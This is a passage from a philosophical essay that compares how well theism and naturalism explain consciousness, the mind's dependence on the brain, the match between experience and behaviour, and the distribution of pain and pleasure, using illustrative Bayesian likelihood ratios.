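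Lowder accepts that theism does not entail *human* consciousness and says only that it is less surprising on theism. That may be right, but the reason must be that God would want conscious creatures, not that God is conscious himself. Oppy illustrates the point in *Critical notice of J.P. Moreland's Consciousness and the Existence of God* (2011), with a story that Moreland (2011) retells in his reply. European explorers reach Australia and find that the people there know advanced mathematics. The explorers decide that this is hardly surprising, since God already knew it, but that plainly doesn't explain anything. Page avoids the problem by leaving God's consciousness out of the evidence.

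### How closely minds depend on brains

In The Secular Frontier's *The Evidential Argument from Physical Minds (APM)* (2012), Lowder summarises the philosopher Michael Tooley's evidence that the mind depends on the brain. Stimulating someone's brain directly can cause a particular experience. Some brain injuries end a person's mental life altogether. Others destroy one ability, and the location of the damage determines which one. Animals with more complex brains have more complex mental abilities, and within a species these abilities grow as the neurons develop.

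One objection compares the brain to a modem. If Lowder's modem broke, he could no longer send messages, but he could still think. Likewise, brain damage might only cut a mind off from the world. Lowder answers that brain injuries can change a person's ability to speak, recognise faces or feel pain, whereas a burglar who stole his computer could not change these abilities in him by tampering with it. A believer in souls could say that the soul needs the brain for thinking as well as for sending messages, but that concedes that thinking depends on the brain.

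Lowder concludes too quickly from this evidence that we have no souls, because a mind might depend on a brain without being one. In *Magical Thinking*, Bailey (2020) collects statements from dualists, who think that the mind is not physical, and almost all of them accept that it depends on the brain. Eric LaRock and Robin Collins, for example, say that hardly any noteworthy dualist has denied that the soul depends in great detail on the physical. So both sides accept the specific fact but disagree about how surprising it is.

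Draper argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the dependence of consciousness on the brain is more surprising on theism than on source physicalism. On source physicalism, the physical world came first and produced the mental, so every mind depends on something physical. On theism, a mind came first, and that mind depends on nothing physical. Draper says it would then be no surprise if our minds were more independent of our brains than they are. He concludes that it is "far from clear" that the evidence about consciousness, when fully stated, significantly favours theism.

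Lowder goes further and gives brain dependence a likelihood of 1 on naturalism, because naturalism rules out minds without bodies. This is a slight exaggeration. Naturalism, as Draper defines it, implies that minds like ours depend on something physical to exist. It does not strictly imply that memory and character depend on it too, since a brain might produce a mind whose memory and character were then independent of the brain. That would be surprising if naturalism were true, however, so a likelihood close to 1 seems reasonable.

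Page uses reasoning much like Draper's when it helps theism. He says that if God is conscious, panpsychism, the view that everything has some kind of consciousness, is slightly more probable, just as one black raven makes it slightly more probable that all ravens are black. By the same reasoning, if God's mind needs no brain, it is slightly more probable that other minds need none.

Page also says that the nature of consciousness "doesn't really matter much" to his argument. He thinks it would matter only if God were unlikely to produce the kind of consciousness we have. But a detail can count against theism without being unlikely on theism. If brain dependence has a likelihood of 50 percent on theism and close to 100 percent on naturalism, it cuts the support from consciousness in half. Page does argue that consciousness is more likely on theism whether it is physical, non-physical or present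 everywhere. For the first two possibilities, though, he mostly asks how likely consciousness would be if that view were true, and he doesn't ask whether theism and naturalism make the view itself equally likely.

### An argument of its own, or half of one

People use the mind's dependence on the brain in two ways. One is as an independent argument against theism, as in Lowder's 2012 post. Lowder takes it as background knowledge that humans exist and have minds, and asks how likely it is on each hypothesis that those minds depend on brains. He concludes that, other evidence held equal, theism is probably false.

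Draper uses the same fact, that consciousness depends on the brain, to complete the argument from consciousness. The detail ratio is then the ratio for brain dependence, so we have to judge how probable that dependence is *given* that there are conscious creatures, however improbable they may be on naturalism.

A naturalist who offers only the independent argument also leaves something out. Lowder's likelihoods assume that human minds exist, which a naturalist may have had little reason to expect. Lowder acknowledges that consciousness may well be evidence for theism. In his 2020 post, he adds that brain dependence doesn't refute the argument from consciousness, because that argument also holds other evidence equal. Both conclusions can be true on those terms, but someone who wants to know what the evidence about minds shows overall still has to combine them. Lowder says he knows of no successful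 argument that brain dependence outweighs consciousness.

### Minds defined by what they do

Vandergriff (2017), in *Naturalism, theism, and multiply realizable mental states*, objects to Draper's reason for expecting non-physical minds on theism. He thinks Draper assumes that God's mind is a mind because it consists of immaterial stuff. According to functionalism, however, a mental state is the state it is because of what it does. Pain, for instance, might be whatever state results from injury and makes a creature try to avoid more of it. What the state is made of doesn't matter, just as a mousetrap can be wood or plastic so long as it catches mice. If functionalism is true, God's immateriality is not part of what makes him a mind.

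This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that theism makes minds immaterial by nature, but Draper doesn't need that claim. If minds can consist of many different things, God had many ways to make them, and only some of those ways involve brains. On naturalism, minds can't be immaterial. So even if functionalism is true, brain dependence should still be less likely on theism than on naturalism, though perhaps by a smaller margin.

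The reply also weakens the argument from consciousness. If pain is just whatever state makes injured animals protect themselves, then evolution was quite likely to produce pain, because animals that protect themselves are more likely to survive. Consciousness is then much less surprising on naturalism, so the first ratio falls along with the weight of the detail.

Page answers this with an argument he credits to the philosopher Alex Pruss. Nobody would hesitate to run 100 billion short random programs on an isolated computer. If more than about one program in 100 billion were conscious, we ought to hesitate, because one of them might suffer terribly. So we must think that consciousness is extremely rare among simple computational systems. Evolution has produced only about five billion species, and it selects for fitness, not consciousness. We should therefore not expect it to produce a conscious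 one, even if functionalism is true.

But random programs can't recognise faces either, and evolution still produced animals that can, because recognising faces is useful. On the functionalist view just described, pain is also useful, so selecting for fitness will often select for it. Pruss's argument depends on a different kind of functionalism, on which the conscious computations have no special connection with the ones that help animals survive. Some functionalists may hold such a view, but a theist can't assume it when borrowing functionalism to answer Draper.

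### Would God tie minds so tightly to brains?

Many theists say that God had reasons to give us bodies. An objector in Lowder's 2012 post suggests that bodies give creatures a location and limit what they know. Collins's point about vulnerability supplies another reason, since people can help or harm one another through their bodies.

Lowder replies that he needs only a comparison. Even if the probability of brain dependence given theism were 0.95, it would still be lower than the probability of 1 given naturalism. That is true, but the ratio would then favour naturalism by only about 1.05, which is negligible. If the reasons for embodiment make brain dependence that likely, it can't offset much evidence for theism.

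But having a body is one thing, and having a mind that depends on it this deeply is another. A soul could see through eyes, act through hands and feel pain when someone hit it on the arm. It could be brave, and others could hurt or comfort it. None of this seems to require that a blow to the head could change its character or take away its memories. The reasons for embodiment make it likely that experience and action pass through the body. They do much less to explain why the ability to think at all should depend on keeping one part of the brain intact. (Dementia is an example of this dependence, and it also came up as evidence about moral agency. It should count only once.)

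Page offers a useful test for such claims when he explains why he argues to God from consciousness and not from tennis. Without assuming that either exists, he can give reasons to expect God to want consciousness, but none to expect God to want tennis. The deep dependence of consciousness on the brain seems closer to tennis. A theist can think of purposes it might serve, but few people would have predicted it from God's goodness alone. Naturalism gives a strong reason to expect it, so a theist who merely has no reason to rule it out is still at a disadvantage.

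Some theists avoid souls altogether. Christian physicalists believe that God made human beings wholly physical, so on their view it is no surprise that our minds depend on brains. Lowder discusses this reply in The Secular Frontier's *The Evidential Argument from Mind-Brain Dependence*, using what Draper calls the "weighted average principle". Let H be Christian physicalism and D the dependence of our minds on our brains. Then

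P(D | T) = P(H | T) × P(D | T & H) + P(not-H | T) × P(D | T & not-H).

Suppose that, if God exists, there is a 30 percent chance that he made us wholly physical. Suppose also that D is certain if he did and has a 20 percent chance if he didn't. The likelihood of D on theism is then 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. Allowing for Christian physicalism has more than doubled the likelihood, from 0.2, but it is still well below the likelihood on naturalism. To make the two roughly equal, theists would have to show that God was nearly certain to make us physical. It doesn't help much that some theist philosophers now believe he did, because they already know how consciousness depends on the brain, and the question is what one should expect from theism before learning that.

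Bailey, a theist, argues that theism gives no special support to the view that we are immaterial. One argument for such support is that theism is simpler if we are immaterial, because theists already believe in one immaterial thinker and would then need only one kind of thinker. Bailey answers that this advantage disappears if we sort thinkers by whether they have bodies, since everyone agrees that we do and God does not. He adds that a God who enjoys variety might well create material thinkers alongside immaterial ones.

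Another argument comes from Leibniz, who imagined a thinking machine the size of a mill. Anyone who walked inside would find parts pushing on one another and nothing that explained a perception. Alvin Plantinga takes this to suggest that no material thing can think. Bailey replies that theists already accept that God thinks without any physical explanation, so they can accept the same of humans, even if humans are wholly material. He calls such thinking "magical", but does not mean the term as an insult.

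Bailey's arguments weaken the case for expecting *souls* on theism, but they do not help a theist who wants to show that theism makes the mind's dependence on the brain likely. If Bailey is right, theism allows for both immaterial souls and material people who think magically, without relying on their brains. Draper needs only the claim that theism leaves more room than naturalism does for minds to be independent of brains.

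### Which estimate decides

Nobody has measured any of these probabilities, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose the probability that conscious creatures exist is 0.8 on theism. Suppose also that, given conscious creatures, the probability that their consciousness depends deeply on the brain is 0.2 on theism and 0.9 on naturalism. The probability of both on theism is then 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. To calculate the same figure for naturalism, we still need to estimate how probable conscious creatures are on naturalism.

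| Likelihood of conscious creatures on naturalism | Consciousness alone | Consciousness and brain dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 to 1 for theism | 2.8 to 1 for naturalism |
| 0.1 | 8 to 1 for theism | 1.8 to 1 for theism |
| 0.001 | 800 to 1 for theism | 178 to 1 for theism |

Brain dependence reduces the support for theism by a factor of 4.5 in every row. This reverses the result in the first row but makes little difference in the last. The combined evidence favors naturalism if the likelihood of conscious creatures given naturalism is above about 0.18. If Christian physicalism raises the likelihood of brain dependence given theism from 0.2 to 0.44, as in the example above, this threshold rises to about 0.39.

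One could dispute the factor of 4.5, but theists have at least some reasons to expect minds with bodies, so a factor in the thousands would be hard to defend. The likelihood of consciousness on naturalism could be almost anything. Page thinks it is low. Oppy thinks that having an experience just is undergoing a process in the brain or something like it, which implies that creatures with the right kind of brain would be conscious whether or not God exists.

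Oppy's view matters even if we don't accept it. If there is a 30 percent chance that he is right, given naturalism and the existence of animals with brains like ours, then the likelihood of consciousness on naturalism is at least 0.3, however improbable consciousness would be if he were wrong. With the other numbers unchanged, the evidence favours naturalism by up to 1.7 to 1 if the likelihood is 0.3, and by more if it is higher. Anyone who puts the likelihood at one in a thousand has to be almost certain that Oppy is mistaken, before counting the fact that anybody is conscious.

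But taking brains as given also helps theists. A God who made such elaborate organs presumably meant them to do something, so brain dependence is less surprising on theism. If its likelihood on theism rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the evidence at the same minimum favours theism again, by about 1.5 to 1.

The probability of consciousness on naturalism also depends on which evidence we have already counted. Collins's design argument rests mainly on the improbability of life on naturalism. Someone who has accepted that argument should estimate how likely consciousness is given both naturalism and life, to avoid counting the same improbability twice. Page holds the laws of nature fixed partly to keep his argument separate from fine-tuning.

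Page admits that later research might show consciousness to be just as likely without God. He compares his argument to the case for diesel cars, which people thought were better for the environment than petrol cars until new data pointed the other way. He doesn't think this made it unreasonable to rely on the earlier data. But our current data already include neuroscientists' findings about the brain.

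## The match between experience and behaviour

Brain dependence is a detail about consciousness that favours naturalism, but other details may favour theism. Brian Cutter and Dustin Crummett (2025) argue from the fit between our experiences and what we do. For example, a burn hurts, pain is a good reason to pull your hand away, and you pull it away. They think God would have reason to arrange this fit, and that it would be extraordinary luck if naturalism were true. If their argument works, a critic who answers the argument from consciousness by citing only brain dependence has understated the evidence too. Their paper, *Psychophysical Harmony*, spread widely online as a preprint before it appeared in Buchak and Zimmerman's *Oxford Studies in Philosophy of Religion*.

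### Two kinds of match

Psychophysical laws determine which experiences go with which brain states. Cutter and Crummett assume that experiences are not physical, and that physical causes are enough to explain everything the body does. Suppose a burn puts your brain into a state that makes you pull away. For all anyone could have known in advance, the laws might have paired that state with any experience at all. They paired it with pain, which gives you a reason to do what the brain state was already making you do. This is an example of what the philosopher Adam Pautz calls *normative harmony*, in which an experience gives us reasons to behave the way the accompanying brain state makes us behave.

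If the laws swapped pleasure and pain, everyone would act exactly as they do now, but they would flinch from pleasure and seek out meals that caused them agony. Perception could have gone wrong in a similar way. The brain state that makes you cup your hands around a ball comes with an experience of something round, but it might have come with one of a triangle or random static.

*Semantic harmony* is the match between our experiences and what we say or judge about them. For example, people say that red looks more like orange than like green, and it does. If the laws linking brain states to experiences had paired every brain state with the same buzzing noise, people would still have said this, but it would have been false.

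The way we name experiences explains some of this match. If everyone saw red things the way we see green ones, "this looks red" would probably still be true, because "looks red" would be our name for that experience. But if all anyone experienced was a buzz, no choice of names would make it true that red looks more like orange than like green.

Saying that the brain causes both the experience and the report doesn't help much either. Cutter and Crummett compare two machines that print words and make sounds. One always crunches before it prints "HIGH" and buzzes softly before it prints "LOUD". The other makes a high-pitched noise before "HIGH" and a loud noise before "LOUD". A common cause inside each machine could explain why particular sounds go with particular words, but not why the second machine's words are true of its sounds.

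In *A Comprehensive Critique of the Argument from Psychophysical Harmony* (2023), Montesinos, Lawal and colleagues question whether false reports of this kind are possible. On a common view, what a thought is about depends partly on what the thinker has been in contact with. If so, someone who had only ever experienced a buzz could make the sounds we make when we talk about red without making the same claims. Cutter and Crummett could still ask why our experiences are so varied, but that is a different question from why our reports are true. Normative harmony seems a safer basis for their argument.

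### Why evolution may not explain the match

Evolution explains why animals have a brain state that detects injury and makes them withdraw, since animals without one die sooner. It also explains why injuries hurt, given that this state comes with pain. But natural selection cannot change the psychophysical laws. If those laws paired the same state with pleasure instead, a burned animal would feel pleasure, pull its paw out of the fire and survive just as well. Cutter and Crummett conclude that the evolutionary explanation presupposes the match between experience and behaviour. Saad (2022) agrees in *Harmony in a panpsychist world*. Selection may explain which experiences creatures have, given what those experiences cause, but not why the experiences have those effects.

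This reasoning is simplest if experiences have no effects, because behaviour would then stay the same whatever anyone felt. Cutter and Crummett say that even if experiences do affect behaviour, pleasure could have caused avoidance. Lawal, who wrote this part of the critique, doubts that we can describe such a case coherently. Suppose your spouse rubs your shoulders and it is agony. You resolve never to have another massage, and then hear yourself asking for one. Lawal says you would be a passive observer of your own body, so it makes little sense to say that your feelings cause what you do.

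A naturalist can use this to argue that natural selection helps to explain the match after all. If pleasure by its nature can only draw creatures towards things, creatures that enjoyed burns would have sought them out and died young. Cutter and Crummett grant that it is at least difficult to imagine pain with radically different effects on the rest of the mind, such as on what we try to do. But they find it easy to imagine pain with strange *physical* effects, such as putting out a candle on the other side of the world. The coincidence that remains in their argument is that our bodies move as we try to move them, and swapping pleasure and pain no longer illustrates it.

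### The ratio of 50

Cutter and Crummett claim that the match is far more probable on theism than on naturalism. Most conceivable sets of psychophysical laws would not produce it, including the simplest, such as a law pairing everything with the same buzzing sensation. God would have a reason to produce it, because it lets creatures respond sensibly to evidence and act on their desires. Békefi (2025), in *Bernáth's Theistic Arguments*, holds that the argument works just as well without appeal to free will.

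To illustrate the calculation, they suppose that the match is 50 times as likely on theism as on naturalism. If naturalism was ten times as probable as theism beforehand, the odds become 1/10 × 50, or 5 to 1 for theism. Nobody has measured the ratio, and they call the numbers artificial, though they also think 50 is "a very conservative estimate". They point out that the match need not be *likely* on theism, as long as it is far less likely on naturalism.

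Physicalists may object that if pain is the state that makes us withdraw, the match was bound to occur. Cutter and Crummett seem right to reject this objection. Most physicalists think that only research could show which physical state pain is, so before doing the research, we would have had to allow that pain might turn out to be a state that makes us seek things. Adding the right answer to naturalism would not help, for the reason Collins gave about enlarged hypotheses.

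But some physicalists hold a stricter view, on which withdrawal is part of what we mean by "pain", so nobody can coherently imagine the swap. Cutter and Crummett assume this view is false. Suppose you give it a 10 percent chance if naturalism is true. The likelihood of the match on naturalism is then at least 0.1, and since no likelihood can exceed 1, the ratio for theism is at most 10. The ratio can reach 50 only if you give the view a chance of 2 percent or less. It is a minority view, but being at least 98 percent confident that it is false is a lot of confidence in a disputed area of philosophy.

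Saad offers another way to make the match less surprising. If panpsychism is true, nearly all physical things are conscious, and most of their experiences may not fit their behaviour at all. It is then less surprising that some experiences do fit. This resembles the appeal to many universes and faces the same objection, that we know *our* experiences fit, not just that *some* do.

The critics also use the argument to challenge theism's prior probability. God's mind matches reality too, since whatever he wills happens and whatever he believes is true. If such a match is very improbable in our case, perhaps it is in his. Cutter and Crummett answer that unlimited power and knowledge are simple properties, so they need not be improbable as a long list of separate matches would be. The critics reply that unlimited power presupposes the match, because a being would not be all-powerful if what it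 willed failed to happen. This dispute is about the prior odds and does not change the likelihood ratio.

### How imperfect is the match?

The match between experience and behaviour is a general fact. Montesinos and colleagues argue that Cutter and Crummett understate the evidence by leaving out the many ways our experiences serve us badly, and that these are more likely on naturalism. Cutter and Crummett take from Pautz a definition of normative harmony on which it holds "in every case", so even a few exceptions would matter. Saad says only that experiences are *often* followed by responses that they give us reason for, which is easier to defend.

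Many of the critics' examples are mistakes about the world, not mismatches between experience and function. In one study, participants were more likely to identify Alexander Hamilton as a former US president than some actual presidents. Some people vividly remember childhood abuse that never happened, and everyone is prone to visual illusions. But someone with a vivid false memory has some reason to believe it, and usually does. The experience fits the person's judgement and behaviour, even though the memory is false. These errors still favour naturalism a little, since God could have given us better brains.

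The same is true of most harmful pleasures and useful pains. An addict takes a drug because it feels good, and a nervous patient avoids injections because they hurt. In both cases the behaviour fits the feeling but leads to bad results later. An addict who craved a drug he no longer enjoyed would be a better example of a mismatch, because his behaviour would no longer fit his pleasure. The critics' cases do count against the more ambitious claim that God arranged our feelings to guide us towards what is good for us.

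Dementia and seizures are also on the list, but they belong with the evidence from brain dependence. The best candidate for a real mismatch comes from an experiment on peripheral vision. Participants looked around scenes in virtual reality while researchers slowly removed the colour from the edges of their view. Many noticed nothing, even when only a small area at the centre still had colour. The critics infer that our experience is much less colourful at the edges than we think. If so, some of our judgements about our own experience are false, which is a failure of semantic harmony. But the brain may instead fill in the missing colour, in which case the participants were right about their experience and wrong about the scene. Either way, the error is slight, and God would have had little reason to prevent it. The result might favour naturalism by 2 to 1, but hardly by more.

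The critics also mention agonising pain, as in torture, burning to death and severe cases of epidermolysis bullosa, a disease in which the skin blisters very easily. These cases are not mismatches, because the pain still goes together with avoidance. But Cutter and Crummett hold that the laws could have paired the withdrawal state with almost any feeling. If so, God could have chosen one just unpleasant enough to give us a good reason to withdraw. Someone who thinks that agony and withdrawal are inseparable can reply that God had no choice, but Cutter and Crummett cannot. Of the critics' examples, agonising pain seems likely to lower the ratio most.

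### What it would take to cancel the ratio

Let M be the fact that experience and behaviour mostly match, and D all the defects just described, including the agony. Suppose that D has a likelihood of 0.9 on naturalism, given M. This seems reasonable for the errors, since a match that arose by luck would probably not be perfect, though it may be too high for the agony. To cancel a ratio of 50, the detail ratio has to be 1/50:

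P(D | T & M) / 0.9 = 1/50, so P(D | T & M) = 0.018.

The defects would therefore need a likelihood of 1.8 percent on theism. Below that, the match and its defects together would favour naturalism.

| Ratio for theism from the match alone | Likelihood of the defects on theism that would cancel it |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 percent |
| 50 | 1.8 percent |
| 1,000 | 0.09 percent |

A smaller effect could still change which hypothesis is more probable. In Cutter and Crummett's example, the match leaves theism ahead by only 5 to 1, because theism started out less probable than its rival. A likelihood of 18 percent for the defects would make the two hypotheses equally probable.

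The errors of memory and perception cannot cancel much of the ratio of 50. Even on the generous estimate that together they favour naturalism by 5 to 1, the agony has to favour it by another 10 to 1. That figure is not absurd, but it comes from the problem of evil and has little to do with whether our experiences fit our behaviour.

### Would God settle for "good enough"?

According to Montesinos and colleagues, Crummett answered this objection in an interview. He said theism leads us to expect laws that are good enough, and that ours are, whereas even that much order would be very surprising on naturalism.

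The critics reply that this depends on how probability is distributed over the possible laws if theism is true. If much of it goes to laws that are mostly harmonious but have serious defects, the evidence supports theism. If nearly all of it goes to laws that are close to perfect, our actual laws may be as improbable on theism as on naturalism. The critics say that Cutter and Crummett need to give a reason to expect the first distribution, and that the goodness of harmony, if anything, suggests the second. This demand is fair, and Cutter and Crummett's paper does not meet it.

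The critics' illustration is less fair. They imagine one robot that makes roughly round objects with random flaws, and another that makes the smoothest spheres it can. If a lumpy ball appears, they argue, we should not credit the second robot. But on Cutter and Crummett's view, laws that nobody designed would almost never produce even a rough match. To reflect that view, the first robot should make objects of every shape, with perhaps one in a million roughly round. If there is even one chance in a thousand that the second robot makes lumpy balls, the ball favours the second robot by 1,000 to 1.

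The critics add that even if our laws are good enough, countless other sets would be too, so ours are astronomically improbable on both hypotheses. They conclude that the match is some evidence for theism, but not incredibly strong evidence. This seems mistaken. Suppose there are a billion possible sets of laws, all equally probable on naturalism, and a thousand are good enough. If God would choose at random from the thousand, our exact laws have a probability of one in a thousand on theism and one in a billion on naturalism. They are therefore a million times more probable on theism, and so is the general fact that the laws are good enough. The other acceptable sets weaken the evidence only if God would prefer some of them to ours.

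The blogger Matthew Adelstein (2023) defends the argument much as Crummett does. He adds that any good theodicy, meaning an explanation of why God permits evil, will also explain the defects in the match. In their rejoinder, Lawal and his co-authors answer that being wrong about colour at the edge of vision builds no virtue and protects nobody's freedom. That is true, but such a small error hardly needs a theodicy. The agony does need one, and whether Adelstein's reply succeeds there depends on how good the available theodicies are.

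In a more recent defence, *The Psychophysical Harmony Argument*, Safizadeh and Mohammadi-Rezaei (2026) separate God's wisdom from his goodness. They say that the match proves there is a wise designer and that suffering does not undermine this proof, but they accept that reconciling the match with perfect goodness takes further argument. If the designer were wise but not perfectly good, as in aesthetic deism, theism would be false. Cutter and Crummett say that the match may support such views just as well as it supports theism. If so, defects that are more surprising on theism than on these alternatives make theism the weaker explanation of the match and the defects together.

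Cutter and Crummett suggest that we might treat suffering as background knowledge and count it in the prior odds. They think the match is such strong evidence that it could outweigh evil even if there is only a very small chance that some theodicy works. This is right if the match favours theism strongly enough. Suppose that suffering like ours is certain on naturalism and has a probability of 1 percent on theism. If the match favours theism by a million to 1, the match and suffering together favour theism by 10,000 to 1. If the match favours theism by only 50 to 1, together they favour naturalism by 2 to 1.

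If suffering is background knowledge, we also have to estimate the likelihood of the match given that suffering. A God who lets people burn to death in agony either has reasons we don't understand or cares less about how we feel than we had supposed. Either possibility makes it harder to predict that he would fit our experiences to our behaviour for our benefit. If this lowered the likelihood of the match on theism from 0.5 to 0.1 and left the likelihood on naturalism unchanged, the ratio between them would fall from 50 to 10.

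## Pain, pleasure and the argument from evil

Collins conceded that suffering can weaken his own argument for God, but philosophers more often use suffering as direct evidence against theism. Draper did so in *Pain and Pleasure: An Evidential Problem for Theists* (1989). Church, McAllister and Spiegel note that most prominent versions of the problem of evil centre on suffering; Draper's also covers pleasure. He compares how likely the known facts about pain and pleasure are on theism and on a rival hypothesis. Since he accuses theists of leaving out evidence, it is fair to ask whether his own argument does the same.

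### Why the bare fact of evil is weak evidence

Some philosophers have argued that any evil would make God's existence impossible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Evidential Problem of Evil* defines evidential arguments as trying to show only that evil makes God's existence unlikely, once we put aside any evidence that God exists.

The simplest evidence to use would be that some evil exists. Benton, Hawthorne and Isaacs argue in "Evil and Evidence" that this must count against God's existence, because the absence of evil would count in favour of it. Callahan (2016), in *On the Problem of Paradise*, accepts that the argument is valid but doubts its premise. The argument is valid because the probabilities of evil and of no evil add up to 1 on each hypothesis, so if theism makes the absence of evil more likely, it must make evil less likely.

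This argument doesn't show that evil is strong evidence. Suppose the probability of a world without evil is 10 percent on theism and 0.1 percent on naturalism. Finding no evil would then favour theism by 100 to 1. But the probability of some evil is 90 percent on theism and 99.9 percent on naturalism, so finding evil favours naturalism by only 1.11 to 1.

What we take as given can even change which hypothesis evil favours. A universe with no conscious creatures would contain no suffering or wrongdoing. Suppose the numbers above hold only *given* that there are conscious creatures, and that the probability of such creatures is 0.8 on theism and 0.1 on naturalism. The likelihood of evil is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 on theism and about 0.1 on naturalism, so the bare fact that evil exists favours theism by about 7 to 1. The premise that an absence of evil would be evidence for God is plausible only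 if we already assume that conscious creatures exist.

Callahan similarly notes that we learn more by observing the world than we would from an oracle who told us only that there is evil. These two bodies of evidence may differ greatly in their bearing on God's existence. Draper's argument avoids this problem because it starts from a much fuller description of what we observe.

### The Hypothesis of Indifference

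Draper's evidence statement, O, includes everything a person has observed about humans and animals feeling pain or pleasure, and everything the person has learned from others on the subject. "Pain" here means any mental or physical suffering. Because O includes pleasure too, a theist can't complain that Draper has counted only the bad.

He compares theism with the Hypothesis of Indifference (HI). According to HI, neither the nature nor the condition of sentient beings on earth (those able to feel) results from a nonhuman person acting out of kindness or malice. A naturalist will normally accept HI, but someone who believes in a creator with no interest in our welfare could accept it too. HI conflicts with theism because a morally perfect creator would care how creatures fared.

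Draper claims that O is antecedently much more probable on HI than on theism. His choice of rival matters because HI does not mention pain or pleasure, so if it leads us to expect O, that is not because O was built into it. The hypothesis that something made the world because it wanted exactly this mixture of pain and pleasure would make O certain, but only because O is built into it, which is the same fault that the dice-loving demon hypothesis has with the sequence of rolls.

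### Three likelihoods

O covers too much to assess all at once, so Draper divides it according to whether pain and pleasure help a creature to survive or reproduce:

- O₁ covers moral agents feeling pain and pleasure that we know to be biologically useful.
- O₂ covers other sentient beings feeling pain and pleasure that we know to be biologically useful.
- O₃ covers any sentient beings feeling pain and pleasure that we do *not* know to be biologically useful.

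A child's hunger belongs to O₁ and a dog's to O₂. The agony of someone trapped in a fire belongs to O₃, since it can no longer help that person escape. O₃ may also include pain whose use nobody has discovered.

The likelihood of O on HI is then

P(O | HI) = P(O₁ | HI) × P(O₂ | HI & O₁) × P(O₃ | HI & O₁ & O₂),

and the same equation holds with theism in place of HI. This extends the two-factor formula by one step. Draper argues that each factor is higher on HI than on theism.

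He begins with useful pain in moral agents. Hearts, lungs and most other parts of the body contribute to survival or reproduction. If nobody designed our feelings with our welfare in mind, we should expect them to work in much the same way. But pain and pleasure, unlike hearts and lungs, are good or bad in themselves. That gives a morally perfect God a reason to treat them differently, and an all-powerful God could keep a creature alive without hurting it. Theism therefore gives us less reason than HI to expect feelings to contribute to survival or reproduction as the other parts do.

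Suppose we know that people feel useful pain. God might have had a special reason for this, such as giving people responsibility for one another. That reason would not apply to voles, so on theism it is still somewhat surprising that they feel useful pain too, whereas on HI it would be surprising if they didn't.

The remaining facts are those in O₃. If HI is true, biologically useless pain is roughly what we should expect from bodies that evolved to feel useful pain. It generally helps an animal to feel pain when fire touches it, but the pain continues even when the animal cannot escape. Other useless pain comes from organs going wrong, as in cancer. If theism is true, we might expect pain and pleasure without a biological use to serve some moral purpose, such as justice or the growth of good character. Yet many people and animals suffer intensely for long periods, many more are far from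 happy, and none of this seems to depend on what they deserve or what would improve them.

Draper gives no numbers, but invented ones show how the factors combine:

| | On HI | On theism | HI to theism |
|---|---|---|---|
| O₁ | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 to 1 |
| O₂, given O₁ | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 to 1 |
| O₃, given O₁ and O₂ | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 to 1 |
| All of O | 0.2 | 0.01 | 20 to 1 |

No single row is decisive, but together they favour HI by 20 to 1. This result depends on judging each row given the rows above it. Someone who has learned that pain warns people of injury already has a good reason to think it does the same for dogs, whichever hypothesis is true. If that reason made O₂ only 1.1 times as likely on HI as on theism, instead of twice as likely, the combined ratio would fall to 11 to 1.

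The same caution applies to individual tragedies. Callahan (2022), in *What to Expect from the God of History*, argues that what we expect of God should depend on what God, if there is one, has already allowed to happen. Anyone who knows that earthquakes have killed people for thousands of years should expect more of them, even assuming theism. Callahan concludes that most particular evils are not evidence against theism. This seems right if we have already counted the history, and it means a critic can't treat every new disaster as independent evidence against theism. But it does not weaken the evidence from the history itself, which is mostly what O is about.

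### Is useful pain evidence for indifference?

The comparison about useful pain in moral agents may be the weakest of the three, because Cutter and Crummett draw the opposite conclusion from closely related facts. Draper thinks feelings that help us survive are more likely on HI, whereas Cutter and Crummett think it would be extraordinary luck, without God, if our feelings fitted what our bodies do.

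The disagreement depends on whether natural selection can act on feelings as it acts on hearts. If pain has effects, or is itself a brain state, then selection can shape it, and Draper's comparison of pain with other parts of the body is good. If epiphenomenalism is true, and experiences have no effects, then pain is not itself biologically useful. It only accompanies a useful brain state, and the naturalist must still answer Cutter and Crummett's question of why the two go together.

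Madden (2021), in *The Evolution of Suffering, Epiphenomenalism, and the Phenomena of Life*, challenges naturalists on this subject while discussing Draper's framing of the debate as a question of whether theism or naturalism better explains the distribution of pain. The challenge is a real problem for naturalists who accept epiphenomenalism, but much less of one for the many naturalists who think that pain is a brain state.

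Suppose that useful pain in moral agents favoured theism by 50 to 1, Cutter and Crummett's illustrative figure for the match, instead of favouring HI by 2 to 1. The other two rows of the table would still favour HI by 10 to 1, but O as a whole would favour theism by 5 to 1. Someone who has already counted the match as evidence for theism should not count it again here. Draper's case looks safest for useless pain, which is also where the problem of evil seems strongest to most people.

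### Theodicies as versions of theism

A theist can reply that God has a good reason to permit suffering. Draper does not ask whether the proposed reason would *justify* God. He asks how much it raises the likelihood of O on theism. Let G be the claim that God permits suffering because people need it to develop courage and compassion. Then

P(O | T) = P(G | T) × P(O | T & G) + P(not-G | T) × P(O | T & not-G).

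This is the weighted average principle that Lowder applied to Christian physicalism. The likelihood of O on theism is a weighted average of its likelihoods on two versions of theism, one on which God has this reason and one on which God doesn't. The weights are the probabilities of the two versions if theism is true.

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that God would have this reason, and that the likelihood of O is 0.03 if so and 0.005 if not. The weighted average is 0.2 × 0.03 + 0.8 × 0.005 = 0.01, the figure in the table. The theodicy therefore reduces the ratio by which O favours HI from 40:1 to 20:1.

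A theodicy can help even if it is probably false, and a theist does not have to prove that God has the reason it describes. But the theodicy must be reasonably likely if God exists, before we consider how much suffering there is, and it must lead us to expect the suffering we find. These requirements tend to conflict. A theist can add details about what God wants to make that suffering more expected, but each added detail makes the theodicy less likely to be true if God exists.

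The courage theodicy illustrates the requirements. A good God would plausibly value courage. But if God allows suffering in order to build courage, we would expect suffering to fall mainly on people who can learn from it, in amounts they can bear. A fawn that burns to death in a forest fire learns nothing, and neither does a baby who dies of a painful disease. Some theodicies may even make parts of O less likely than theism alone does. For example, if God's purpose is to improve our characters, it is more surprising that so much suffering embitters people.

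A theodicy appealing to free will has a similar gap. It gives God a reason to let people hurt one another, but not to let them get cancer. Even where it applies, a good God might limit how much harm we can do, just as parents who value their children's independence still keep loaded guns away from them.

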